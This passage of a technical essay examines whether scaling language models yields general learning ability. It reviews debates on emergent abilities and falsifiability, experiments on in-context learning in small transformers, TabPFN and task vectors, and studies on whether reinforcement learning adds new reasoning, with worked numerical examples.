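A steady improvement in the first column produces a long flat stretch and then a steep climb in the second. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, discuss experiments by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues that showed this effect. Jumps in the arithmetic scores of GPT models disappeared when the team counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. The team could also create sudden jumps in the measured performance of vision models by choosing a suitable score.

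This explains much of the suddenness, but it doesn't make the abilities unreal. An accountant can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct, so the steep column is often the one that matters. But this explanation does make a jump in a score poor evidence that a new mechanism has formed inside the network.

### A weak hypothesis and a strong one

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that people make under the name of scaling. On the weak scaling hypothesis, the error on held-out data falls as a power law of computation. On the strong one, new cognitive abilities emerge as the error falls. (Branwen uses the same adjectives differently. In that essay's weak version, people still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind and then scale it up, while in the strong version one scalable design is enough.)

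The weak hypothesis is easy to refute in principle, because the loss curve could flatten. The philosophers quote exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 from earlier work, but GPT-3's is −0.048, so the steady power-law shape matters more than any particular exponent. They consider the weak hypothesis uninteresting by itself, since people care about loss only because they think it tracks ability.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nothing could refute the strong hypothesis as stated, because it does not specify which abilities will emerge, or when. If a larger model shows a new ability, supporters can count it as a success, and if it doesn't, they can say that the next one will. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that researchers have no good theory of what to measure. Human intelligence tests work because scores on different tests correlate in people, and nobody has shown that the tests measure the same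 thing in a language model.

The record supports much of this complaint. In 2020 Branwen extrapolated the GPT-3 curve to a thousand times the computation, asked what a model with that loss could do, and answered "I don't know." Six years later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matched models' abilities to their loss on a held-out sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of written reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. (These figures aren't comparable with GPT-3's 1.73, which comes from web text.) Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand that the abilities would appear at these levels.

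Perhaps the best reply is to drop unpredictability from the hypothesis, since the causal argument doesn't need it. The argument implies that a model with lower loss, trained by the same recipe, will do better on a broad range of tasks that draw on the skills people use in writing, including tasks that examiners invent after its training. Examiners can specify that range in advance, and the claim will fail if scores stay flat while loss keeps falling.

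*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, a critic's essay on the forum LessWrong, has already proposed such a test. It predicts that newer models will barely improve at unfamiliar games as complex as chess, even as their loss and their scores on ordinary benchmarks improve. It argues that prediction rewards a model for learning every pattern in the data, useful or not. A network trained to predict the moves in all recorded chess games has to learn how weak players blunder as well as how strong ones win. Those games fill several gigabytes, while the chess engine Stockfish takes up 3 or 4 megabytes.

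The chess example shows that prediction is an inefficient way to acquire a skill, but not that the skill fails to develop. Predicting a grandmaster's moves still requires some grasp of good chess, and later training by reward can favour strong play over weak play. But the forecast about new games is fair, because it could prove wrong.

The reply prevents supporters from citing a single striking ability as a confirmed prediction, because the revised hypothesis predicts a trend but not when a given ability will arrive. Pachocki's own forecast shows how hard it is to be more specific. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, but he doesn't name them and allows that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. If the company reached that level and saw nothing new, that wouldn't refute the forecast.

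Researchers can also test whether lower prediction error leads to greater ability. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin treat this as a separate hypothesis with some support. For example, a network trained on Othello moves learned to represent the state of the board, and its choice of moves depended on that representation. In this one small case, a network modelled the source of its data.

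### What the names imply

Some sceptics reply to the scaling argument that a neural network is a function approximator, a flexible curve that people fit to recorded examples, and that words such as "neural" and "training" make it sound like an animal. A straight line fitted by least squares does not contain the least-squares procedure, so they see no reason to expect a more complicated curve to contain a learner.

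Describing a network as a fitted input-output function is accurate, and a useful reminder that its behaviour depends on its data as much as on the loss. But the description doesn't imply a limit on what the network can do, because the examples can be anything. A function fitted to thousands of invented temperature scales can itself be a way of learning new ones. The term "function approximator" covers the temperature formula, a chess engine and a Python interpreter, so applying it to a system doesn't show how capable the system is, or give any reason to expect that the system can learn.

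A similar problem affects the word "intelligence". In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange published on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that grows with scale. He compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful measurement but doesn't explain how a car moves. He prefers to define intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment. On this definition, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and engineers can expect better and better gadgets instead of one all-purpose algorithm.

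Aaronson replied with a thought experiment about a simulation of Albert Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity within hours. Anyone would call such a system superintelligent, he argued, so the concept makes sense even without a definition, and whether people can build one is an engineering question.

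Pinker objected that a thousandfold speed-up hardly helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, and that what counts is knowing where to look. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would already have that talent. This answers the objection, but the example already includes the mechanism whose origin is in dispute, so it doesn't show that training larger networks on text would produce anything like Einstein's talent, and Aaronson did not claim that it would.

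Pinker's comparison with horsepower applies well to loss, which summarises a model's performance without describing its workings. His demand for a mechanism is also reasonable, but the scaling argument does propose one, which is that training installs learning procedures in the weights, and experiments can look for these procedures. His scepticism about large networks was less well founded. He admitted that GPT-3 had already refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do, and he supported his case by observing that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief.

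### Doubts from Sutton and Sutskever

Two of the people who did most to inspire the scaling hypothesis have since criticised what came of it. In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate what people say, when they should be learning what happens in the world as a result of their actions, and that they have no goal against which experience could correct them. He thinks they may turn out to be another example of the bitter lesson, because they absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge as well as using enormous computation, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

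Sutton's criticism is strongest against pretraining. Developers now also train models with rewards, and a model whose program fails its tests gets feedback on what happened. His complaint that models stop learning once they are in use still applies to any system with frozen weights.

Sutskever, by then running his own company, told the same podcaster in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique, but may still be a worse programmer than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to a new age of research.

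This is compatible with what Sutskever said in 2023. Excellent prediction may require understanding, and models may still acquire that understanding slowly and unevenly. Falling loss can't refute his complaint, which was about how much training a model needs and how well it performs outside the training distribution. Held-out data usually resemble the training data, so a low loss shows only that a model generalises within that distribution.

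### Whether new methods count as scaling

Loss was falling slowly when Sutskever spoke. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures OpenAI had published for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence against the common belief that pretraining had stopped bringing improvements. The held-out sample was small, which leaves some room for measurement error, but a change this large makes it hard to argue that the curve has flattened.

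Models improved a great deal even during the slow years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining loss. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the original scaling laws for language models, compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, lists the figures.

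| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points but have almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had this extra training. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss and scored ten points above GPT-4o, but below o1 and o3. So lower loss went with greater ability in the one comparison here between models with broadly similar later training, but the later training made a bigger difference than the loss did.

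Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. He calls computation perhaps the most important resource for research, but writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth of capabilities. His colleague Sam McCandlish made the same point about recent models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is about 320 times GPT-3's computation. By GPT-3's scaling formula, a 320-fold increase would lower the loss only from 1.73 to 1.31.

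Many inventions let a developer reach the same loss with less computation, which has much the same effect as buying more computers. Critics could conclude from the success of such inventions that scaling has failed, but that doesn't follow. Invention and scaling are also hard to separate because, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many new algorithms give little benefit in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a change in network design saves 10% at one scale and makes training four times as efficient at another. Sutton favoured exactly this sort of method in his lesson.

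Reinforcement learning is a harder case because it changes what the model learns from. It is still a form of fitting, so its success supports the broad claim that fitting functions can produce wide-ranging abilities, but counts against the narrower claim that predicting more text with larger models is enough. Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as drawing out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If so, some of o3's lead over GPT-4o would be due to pretraining.

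But if every improvement counts as scaling, the hypothesis becomes as empty as a reward chosen to fit the faulty street lamp. As with Roitblat's list of human contributions, it matters more whether people have to step in again for each new task. They need to supply a more efficient network design only once. Reward training falls between contributing once and contributing again for each task, because people build environments and scoring rules for kinds of work, such as coding and mathematics. If this training also improves a model's work in fields where nobody has built a reward, that supports the broad form of the scaling hypothesis. If each new field needs its own environments, much of the generality still comes from the people who build them.

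## Experiments on learning from examples with fixed weights

Researchers find it hard to tell whether a large language model has learned a procedure or stored the answers, because nobody knows every task in its training text. Since 2022, they have trained small networks on tasks they invented, so they can be sure that a test task is new. These experiments come closest to directly testing whether a fitted function can itself build functions.

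Most of them use meta-learning and follow the same steps.

1. Choose a family of functions, such as straight lines. Draw one at random and evaluate it at random inputs, which gives a sequence of pairs.
2. Train a transformer to predict each output in the sequence from the pairs before it, drawing a function anew for every sequence.
3. Freeze the weights and give the network pairs from a function that was not in its training.
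4. Compare its predictions with those of a known algorithm that receives the same pairs.

### Learning lines, trees and small networks

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on 32 million random functions, each of which multiplies 20 inputs by their own coefficients and adds up the results. Twenty exact examples are just enough to determine such a function. They then tested the transformer on new functions with its weights fixed. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, while least squares reaches zero error after 20.

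The network could not have done this by looking up a similar function from its training, because even the best match among the 32 million training functions would have given an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues used only 10,000 different functions in training, the best match would have given an error of about 0.5, but the network did almost as well as before.

Its procedure was not exactly least squares, though. Tripling the coefficients raised the error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.028, and tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. Least squares would still have made no error in either case.

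The team then trained a separate transformer for each of several harder families of functions. One family was decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, in this case about whether particular inputs were positive.

| Family | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 of 20 inputs relevant | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso, which favours few coefficients) |
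| Small neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network trained on the examples) |
| Decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost, a popular tree-fitting program) |

The comparison on trees favored the transformer. Its training on millions of trees of exactly this kind had given it an inductive bias that suited them, while XGBoost is designed to fit many other kinds as well. When the researchers gave XGBoost only the sign of each input, its error halved to 0.31. The transformer's error was still much lower, with no change to its weights.

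People also helped the training by starting with simple functions and gradually making them harder. Without this, a network trained on functions with 50 inputs had barely improved after 500,000 steps.

### A regression by hand

A network with frozen weights can carry out a regression. For example, suppose the function has the form y = wx, and the network receives the pairs (1, 1.4) and (2, 3.1), followed by the new input 3. The true slope is 1.5, so the right answer is 4.5, but the outputs in the two pairs contain some noise.

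For lines through the origin, least squares gives

w = Σxy / Σx² = (1 × 1.4 + 2 × 3.1) / (1² + 2²) = 7.6 / 5 = 1.52,

and predicts 4.56. Gradient descent gets there gradually. Starting from a slope of 0, each step adds a tenth of Σx(y − wx).

| Step | Slope | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 1.425 | 4.275 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 1.52. The prediction after one step can also be written without mentioning a slope:

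0.1 × [1.4 × (1 × 3) + 3.1 × (2 × 3)] = 2.28.

This is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by the product of its own input and the new input. Transformers compute such weighted sums through attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the input. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) gives weights with which one layer of simplified attention performs one step of gradient descent, so a deeper network can perform more steps. Each layer improves the estimate of the slope without changing the network's weights.

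Von Oswald and colleagues also trained simplified transformers on small regression tasks and found strong evidence that training arrives at the same construction. Others have disputed which algorithm the networks use. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found that the predictions could resemble gradient descent, exact least squares or a variant called ridge regression, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method, which also takes the curvature of the loss into account. In the example, successive steps of such a method could reduce the error to a half, a quarter and then a sixteenth of its original size, while gradient descent reduces it to a half, a quarter and then an eighth.

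The dispute over the algorithm doesn't affect the main result, which is that in these small cases training found the weights that a learning algorithm needs. The theorems about transformers had left open whether it would.

### How varied the training tasks must be

A network could also answer the example by retrieval. Suppose its training included only the slopes −1, 0.5 and 1. It could check how well each one fits the two pairs and average them, giving each a weight proportional to

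exp(−E / 2σ²),

where E is the sum of squared errors on the pairs and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. The slope 1 has an error of 1.37 and the slope 0.5 has an error of 5.22, so the slope 1 gets about 2,200 times as much weight. The slope −1 gets practically none. The network then predicts 3.00, because 1 is the closest slope it has stored.

Ridge regression allows any slope but pulls its estimate slightly towards zero. Here it divides 7.6 by 5 + 0.25 instead of 5, which gives a slope of 1.45 and a prediction of 4.34. If the slopes come from a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1, no method does better on average.

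In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used this contrast to find out what a network had learned. They trained networks on different numbers of functions and compared each network's predictions with those of both methods. Each function had eight coefficients, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy pairs. With up to about 64 training functions, the networks behaved like the retrieval method and did badly on new functions. With more, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

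The threshold for this change lay between 16,384 and 32,768 functions for the main network. Below it, longer training on the same functions brought the predictions closer to retrieval, while above it, longer training brought them closer to ridge regression. This happened even though the set of functions was still finite and retrieval would have achieved a lower training loss. The network could therefore solve new tasks only because it did not fully minimise the training loss.

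This supports the scaling argument at its weakest step, because training doesn't reward a procedure for working on tasks outside the training data. The networks in this experiment acquired such a procedure anyway once storing every function became difficult enough, much as Branwen had argued for arithmetic. But deeper or wider networks had a higher threshold, presumably because they have more room to store tasks. Larger models may therefore need more varied data before they stop memorising.

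The new functions in that study came from the same bell curve as the training functions. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used functions with ten coefficients, which we can picture as an arrow in ten-dimensional space. They trained networks only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on the rest. Networks trained on a narrow range did well only near that range. Once the range reached about 120 degrees, they did about equally well in every direction, including the one opposite the centre of the training range.

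The excluded region was smaller than the angle suggests, because in ten dimensions about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of any given one. Still, the most distant test functions were nearly 60 degrees from anything in training, and a predictor optimal for the training functions would have chosen the nearest trained direction and failed. Goddard and colleagues found some ability to generalise even when training covered only directions within 45 degrees of a given one, less than 1% of the total.

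Generality was also a disadvantage when there were few examples. In those cases, the specialised networks beat least squares on functions from their own range because they relied on stronger assumptions about the answer.

### Functions outside the trained families

The main experiments in those two studies used only linear functions, although Goddard and colleagues saw similar transitions with nonlinear ones. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, took networks the same size as Garg and colleagues' and trained them on mixtures of function families. One mixture combined linear functions that depended on all 20 inputs with linear functions that depended on only two. The network had to infer the kind of function from the examples, and it did almost as well on each kind as a network trained on that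 kind alone.

Another mixture consisted of straight lines and waves. The network fitted new lines and new waves well, but its predictions became erratic when the researchers added a line and a wave together in roughly equal parts. It also failed on waves much faster or slower than was typical in training, which would have appeared in only about 100 of the billion training sequences.

A person who understood both lines and waves might well think of adding them, but the network's training never rewarded this, since every sequence came from one family or the other. The failure fits Chollet's claim that networks cannot combine their stored programs into new ones, but two families are too few to test the claim properly. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found suggests a fairer test, which would train a network on thousands of combinations and test it on others. Yadlowsky and colleagues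 also tried to train a version that handled numbers as tokens, as a language model does, but could not reduce its loss significantly, so it is unclear how far their results apply to language models.

In earlier work by Garg and colleagues, a transformer trained on functions computed by small neural networks could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. This is some transfer, but small neural networks can approximate linear functions closely, so linear functions were not really a new family.

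### Any small table of data

Frank Hutter's group at the University of Freiburg applied the same design to a practical problem, predicting one column of a table from the others. Hospitals, banks and laboratories keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each case and a column for each property. An analyst may want to predict, for instance, whether a patient will need to return to hospital. The usual approach is to fit a new function for each table, often after trying many settings. The group's system, TabPFN, instead takes in the whole table together with the new rows and returns predictions in one pass, without changing its weights.

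TabPFN learned to do this by training only on artificial tables. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), which extends the method to sorting rows into groups, the training used about 130 million of them. A random recipe generated each table by making some properties depend on others, often nonlinearly and with added noise. TabPFN received some rows with their answers and had to predict those for the rest.

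According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the first version of TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 numerical columns. It could sort cases into categories but not predict quantities. The version that Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 does both. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025), which tests this version on soil maps, describes it as intended for tables of up to 10,000 rows. Hollmann and colleagues reported that, on classification tasks in that range, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

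Later systems can handle larger tables. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes TabICL, which trained on invented tables of up to 60,000 rows and can handle 500,000. Some of the computation has moved from training to use. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that the system must process all the example rows for each prediction, and that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of rows.

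TabPFN is a much broader procedure B than least squares. It can fit curves, thresholds and interactions between columns without an analyst choosing the form of the function, and it works on real tables it wasn't trained on. But the designers of the invented tables it was trained on had to anticipate what real ones are like. They evidently didn't anticipate everything, because *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued the training on real tables and improved the results on 29 small datasets. Someone also has to turn the problem into a table and choose the column to predict, which is often the hard part.

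### Training on random programs

The most ambitious way to widen the training tasks is to include every pattern that a computer can produce. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of random programs. If data, network size and running time were unlimited and training always found the best weights, the networks' predictions would converge to those of Solomonoff induction.

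Their programs used a language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols, and the network had to predict each symbol from the ones before it. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. In a separate experiment, the team trained networks on random sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent ones. Researchers know the optimal prediction method for these sources, and the largest transformer matched its performance.

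The results on transfer were weaker. The team trained transformers on random programs and then tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Accuracy rose only slightly. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that random programs need not resemble tasks that people care about. Almost no random program will play chess, for example, though one could in principle. Transformers also failed when the sequences grew from 256 symbols to 1,024. LSTMs, an older kind of network, did better.

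Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that a network can come very close to the ideal on average and still do badly on rare tasks. Suppose its expected loss over a whole sequence is a thousandth of a bit above the lowest possible. Averaged over the training tasks, its total squared error is then higher than the ideal predictor's by less than 0.001. Now consider a task that makes up one in a million of the training sequences. The ideal predictor's total error on it is at most about 14. For the network, the guarantee has a further term, the excess loss divided by the task's share of the training data:

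0.001 / 0.000001 = 1,000.

Li and Teng show that errors of this order can occur. If developers increase the task's share to one in a thousand, the extra term falls to 1. The theorem implies that a low average loss cannot rule out failures on rare tasks. It doesn't imply that a trained network *will* fail on them, and the networks in the linear experiments did better outside their training range than an ideal predictor would have. The theorem also explains why developers often add data for a weak area, which is another way people supply breadth.

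Two other papers add to these doubts. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's result that no computable approximation of Solomonoff induction can keep its optimality, though a learner could fall well short of optimal and still be very general. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that accurate prediction does not by itself show that a network favours short programs, since the network may have learned only statistical regularities.

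Experiments with ordinary data also show limited transfer. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on raw bytes of text, images and audio. One network could predict several of these well, but networks generally did poorly on kinds of data missing from their training. The researchers contrast this with large foundation models, which transfer better.

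### Retrieval and learning in language models

Language models have trained on far more kinds of task than any of these networks, but researchers can't control which ones. Researchers can still look inside a model while it learns from examples, as Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) did in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*.

1. They gave the model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by an irrelevant word and an arrow.
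2. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) at the last arrow, partway through its layers. They call this list of numbers a task vector.
3. They ran the model again on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the activations at the arrow with the task vector.

The model could then answer "Yellow". On 18 simple tasks, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models achieved with the examples in view. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10–20% accuracy. A vector could also override the examples. When the examples showed picking the last item of a list but the vector came from a task of picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

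Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to a small number of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, they added up what 10 of the 448 heads produced on examples of a task. The resulting "function vector" could make the model do the task in quite different text. When the largest model they tested was given no examples, adding such vectors raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 8% to 84%. They conclude that the vector triggers a procedure the model already has, rather than performing the task itself.

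This is weaker evidence than it looks for the sceptical view that models only retrieve stored functions, because many of the tasks could only be solved by retrieval. Nobody can learn the capital of France by studying the capitals of other countries, so the examples could only indicate which stored facts to use. A compact summary of the examples also does not by itself show retrieval. In the worked regression, the slope 1.52 is such a summary, and a fixed rule applies it to each new input, but the function it describes need not have been stored anywhere.

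These vectors also leave part of the process unexplained. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that a task vector works like a single example blended from all the others. They predicted that it would therefore fail on certain one-to-one mappings that one example cannot convey, and tests on real language models confirmed this. They got better results by inserting several vectors. Todd and colleagues found that adding two function vectors sometimes made a model perform a combination of the two tasks, which is weak evidence against the claim that stored programs cannot be combined.

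A better way to separate retrieval from learning is to use examples whose answers could not have been stored. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) traces this distinction to Jane Pan and colleagues, who tested it in 2023. In one condition, they gave language models examples with random labels, so the models could recognise the kind of task but learn nothing from how inputs and labels were paired. The models still did better than chance, but larger models and more examples brought no further improvement. In another condition, they replaced meaningful labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary symbols, so the models had to learn from the examples what each symbol meant. In this condition, performance improved with both larger models and more examples.

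Models therefore both recognise tasks from training and learn from the examples, and the latter becomes more important with scale. Later work has located these two modes in different parts of the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that some attention heads track which answers are possible and others make the right one more likely. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds four separate circuits in small transformers, including one that recognises tasks from training and one that extracts statistics from the new sequence.

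The models learned only modest things in these tests. A model that works out that "@" stands for a positive review has learned a new label for a distinction it could already make. The regression experiments involve more learning because the network has to estimate numbers it has never stored, but only within a family of functions that people chose.

These experiments show that a fitted function can contain a learning procedure, but they give much less evidence that the procedure is general. Learned procedures have worked on new functions from the families used in training, and sometimes on functions well outside the part of a family that training covered. TabPFN, which has the widest range of any procedure in these controlled studies, works on small tables. Transfer to a different family was either slight or involved functions that the trained family could already approximate. If the same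 holds for language models, the range of tasks they can learn from examples depends mainly on how many kinds of task they were trained on.

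## Whether new abilities and concepts can be learned after pretraining

Most of the variety in a language model's training comes from pretraining. Developers then train it by reward, and users later give it documents and problems that no developer prepared it for. Perhaps reward training only brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, and the finished model can't learn a subject that was missing from its training. If so, the choice of pretraining text largely sets the limits of what the model can do.

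### Many attempts at the same problem

After reward training on problems whose answers a program can check, a model gets more problems right on the first attempt than the base model, its version before this training. It may have learned to solve problems the base model couldn't, or it may just be more reliable on problems the base model could already solve sometimes.

Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

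1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one in 30% of its attempts and the other in 2%. Reward training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Someone who wants a single answer should use the trained model. But the base model can solve a problem that the trained one can't.

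Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of questions, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. In another run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

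A model that makes hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by luck, so the team read some of the solutions. Among the hardest school-level problems that the base model had solved, 24 out of 25 had at least one correct derivation. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training does not produce new reasoning, which fits Roitblat's view that reward only selects among existing actions. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the whole curve.

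Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion the same year with ProRL, which continues reward training for much longer than usual. They reported that it expanded the range of problems a model could solve, especially on tasks where the base model did badly, such as a set of two-dimensional letter puzzles. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's gains kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems but levelled off on others.

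*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 reward-trained models, including a later version of ProRL, with their base models on physics and mathematics. It divides each gain in first-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part subtracts the base model's score on problems that the trained model always got wrong. Under tight token limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. On one group of problems with a 4,000-token limit, the base models scored 44% and the trained models scored 68%. With a 64,000-token limit, the base models scored 80%.

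Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Even this may be an overestimate, because when Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just five were confirmed as newly solvable. The base model solved most of the others when it had more attempts. A separate check covered problems that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model solved more often. In 26 cases, one step made the difference. The base model had written that step in another attempt in all 26, but it often failed to follow the step through.

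This is good evidence that most of the measured gain in these models came from better use of existing abilities. But the models had at most 32 billion weights, and all of them could already reason at length before reward training, which left less for it to add. Larger training runs at the leading companies may give different results.

### Problems the model never solves

The usual training method explains much of this result. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and the method compares each solution with the others:

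A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r is the solution's reward, r̄ is the group's average and σ is the standard deviation. If one of eight attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the success gets an A of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Training then makes the successful solution more likely. If all eight fail, every r equals the average, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts produces a useful group of eight only about once in 125 tries.

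Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a way around this with five models. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reward training. Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. So a few worked solutions can help a model solve problems that it doesn't learn to solve from reward alone, but a teacher wrote those solutions and supplied the ideas that the model had failed to find.

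Partial credit can have the same effect without a worked solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured tape. They invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles. Their base model, with four billion weights, attempted each of 100 test puzzles 128 times and solved none, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

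1. Rewarding only complete solutions got nowhere, as the formula predicts.
2. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions.
3. The team then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs succeeded.
4. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving nearly every test puzzle.

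This is hard to describe as selecting solutions that the base model already produced. A person did have to see that partial credit would help and know when to withdraw it. Sun and colleagues also tested how well such skills transfer, using programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Models trained separately on rotating containers and rotating objects made some progress when both rotated at once. They did badly when the problem called for a different approach, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the motion repeat.

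### Long chains of familiar steps

Reward training can also make a new problem solvable without teaching the model any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies to reasoning steps the same arithmetic that makes scores on ten-token answers climb steeply. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it succeeds in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts. Raising each step to 70% gives 0.7⁵, or 17%. With ten steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 1 in 170,000, which would look like inability in any practical test, to 1 in 35.

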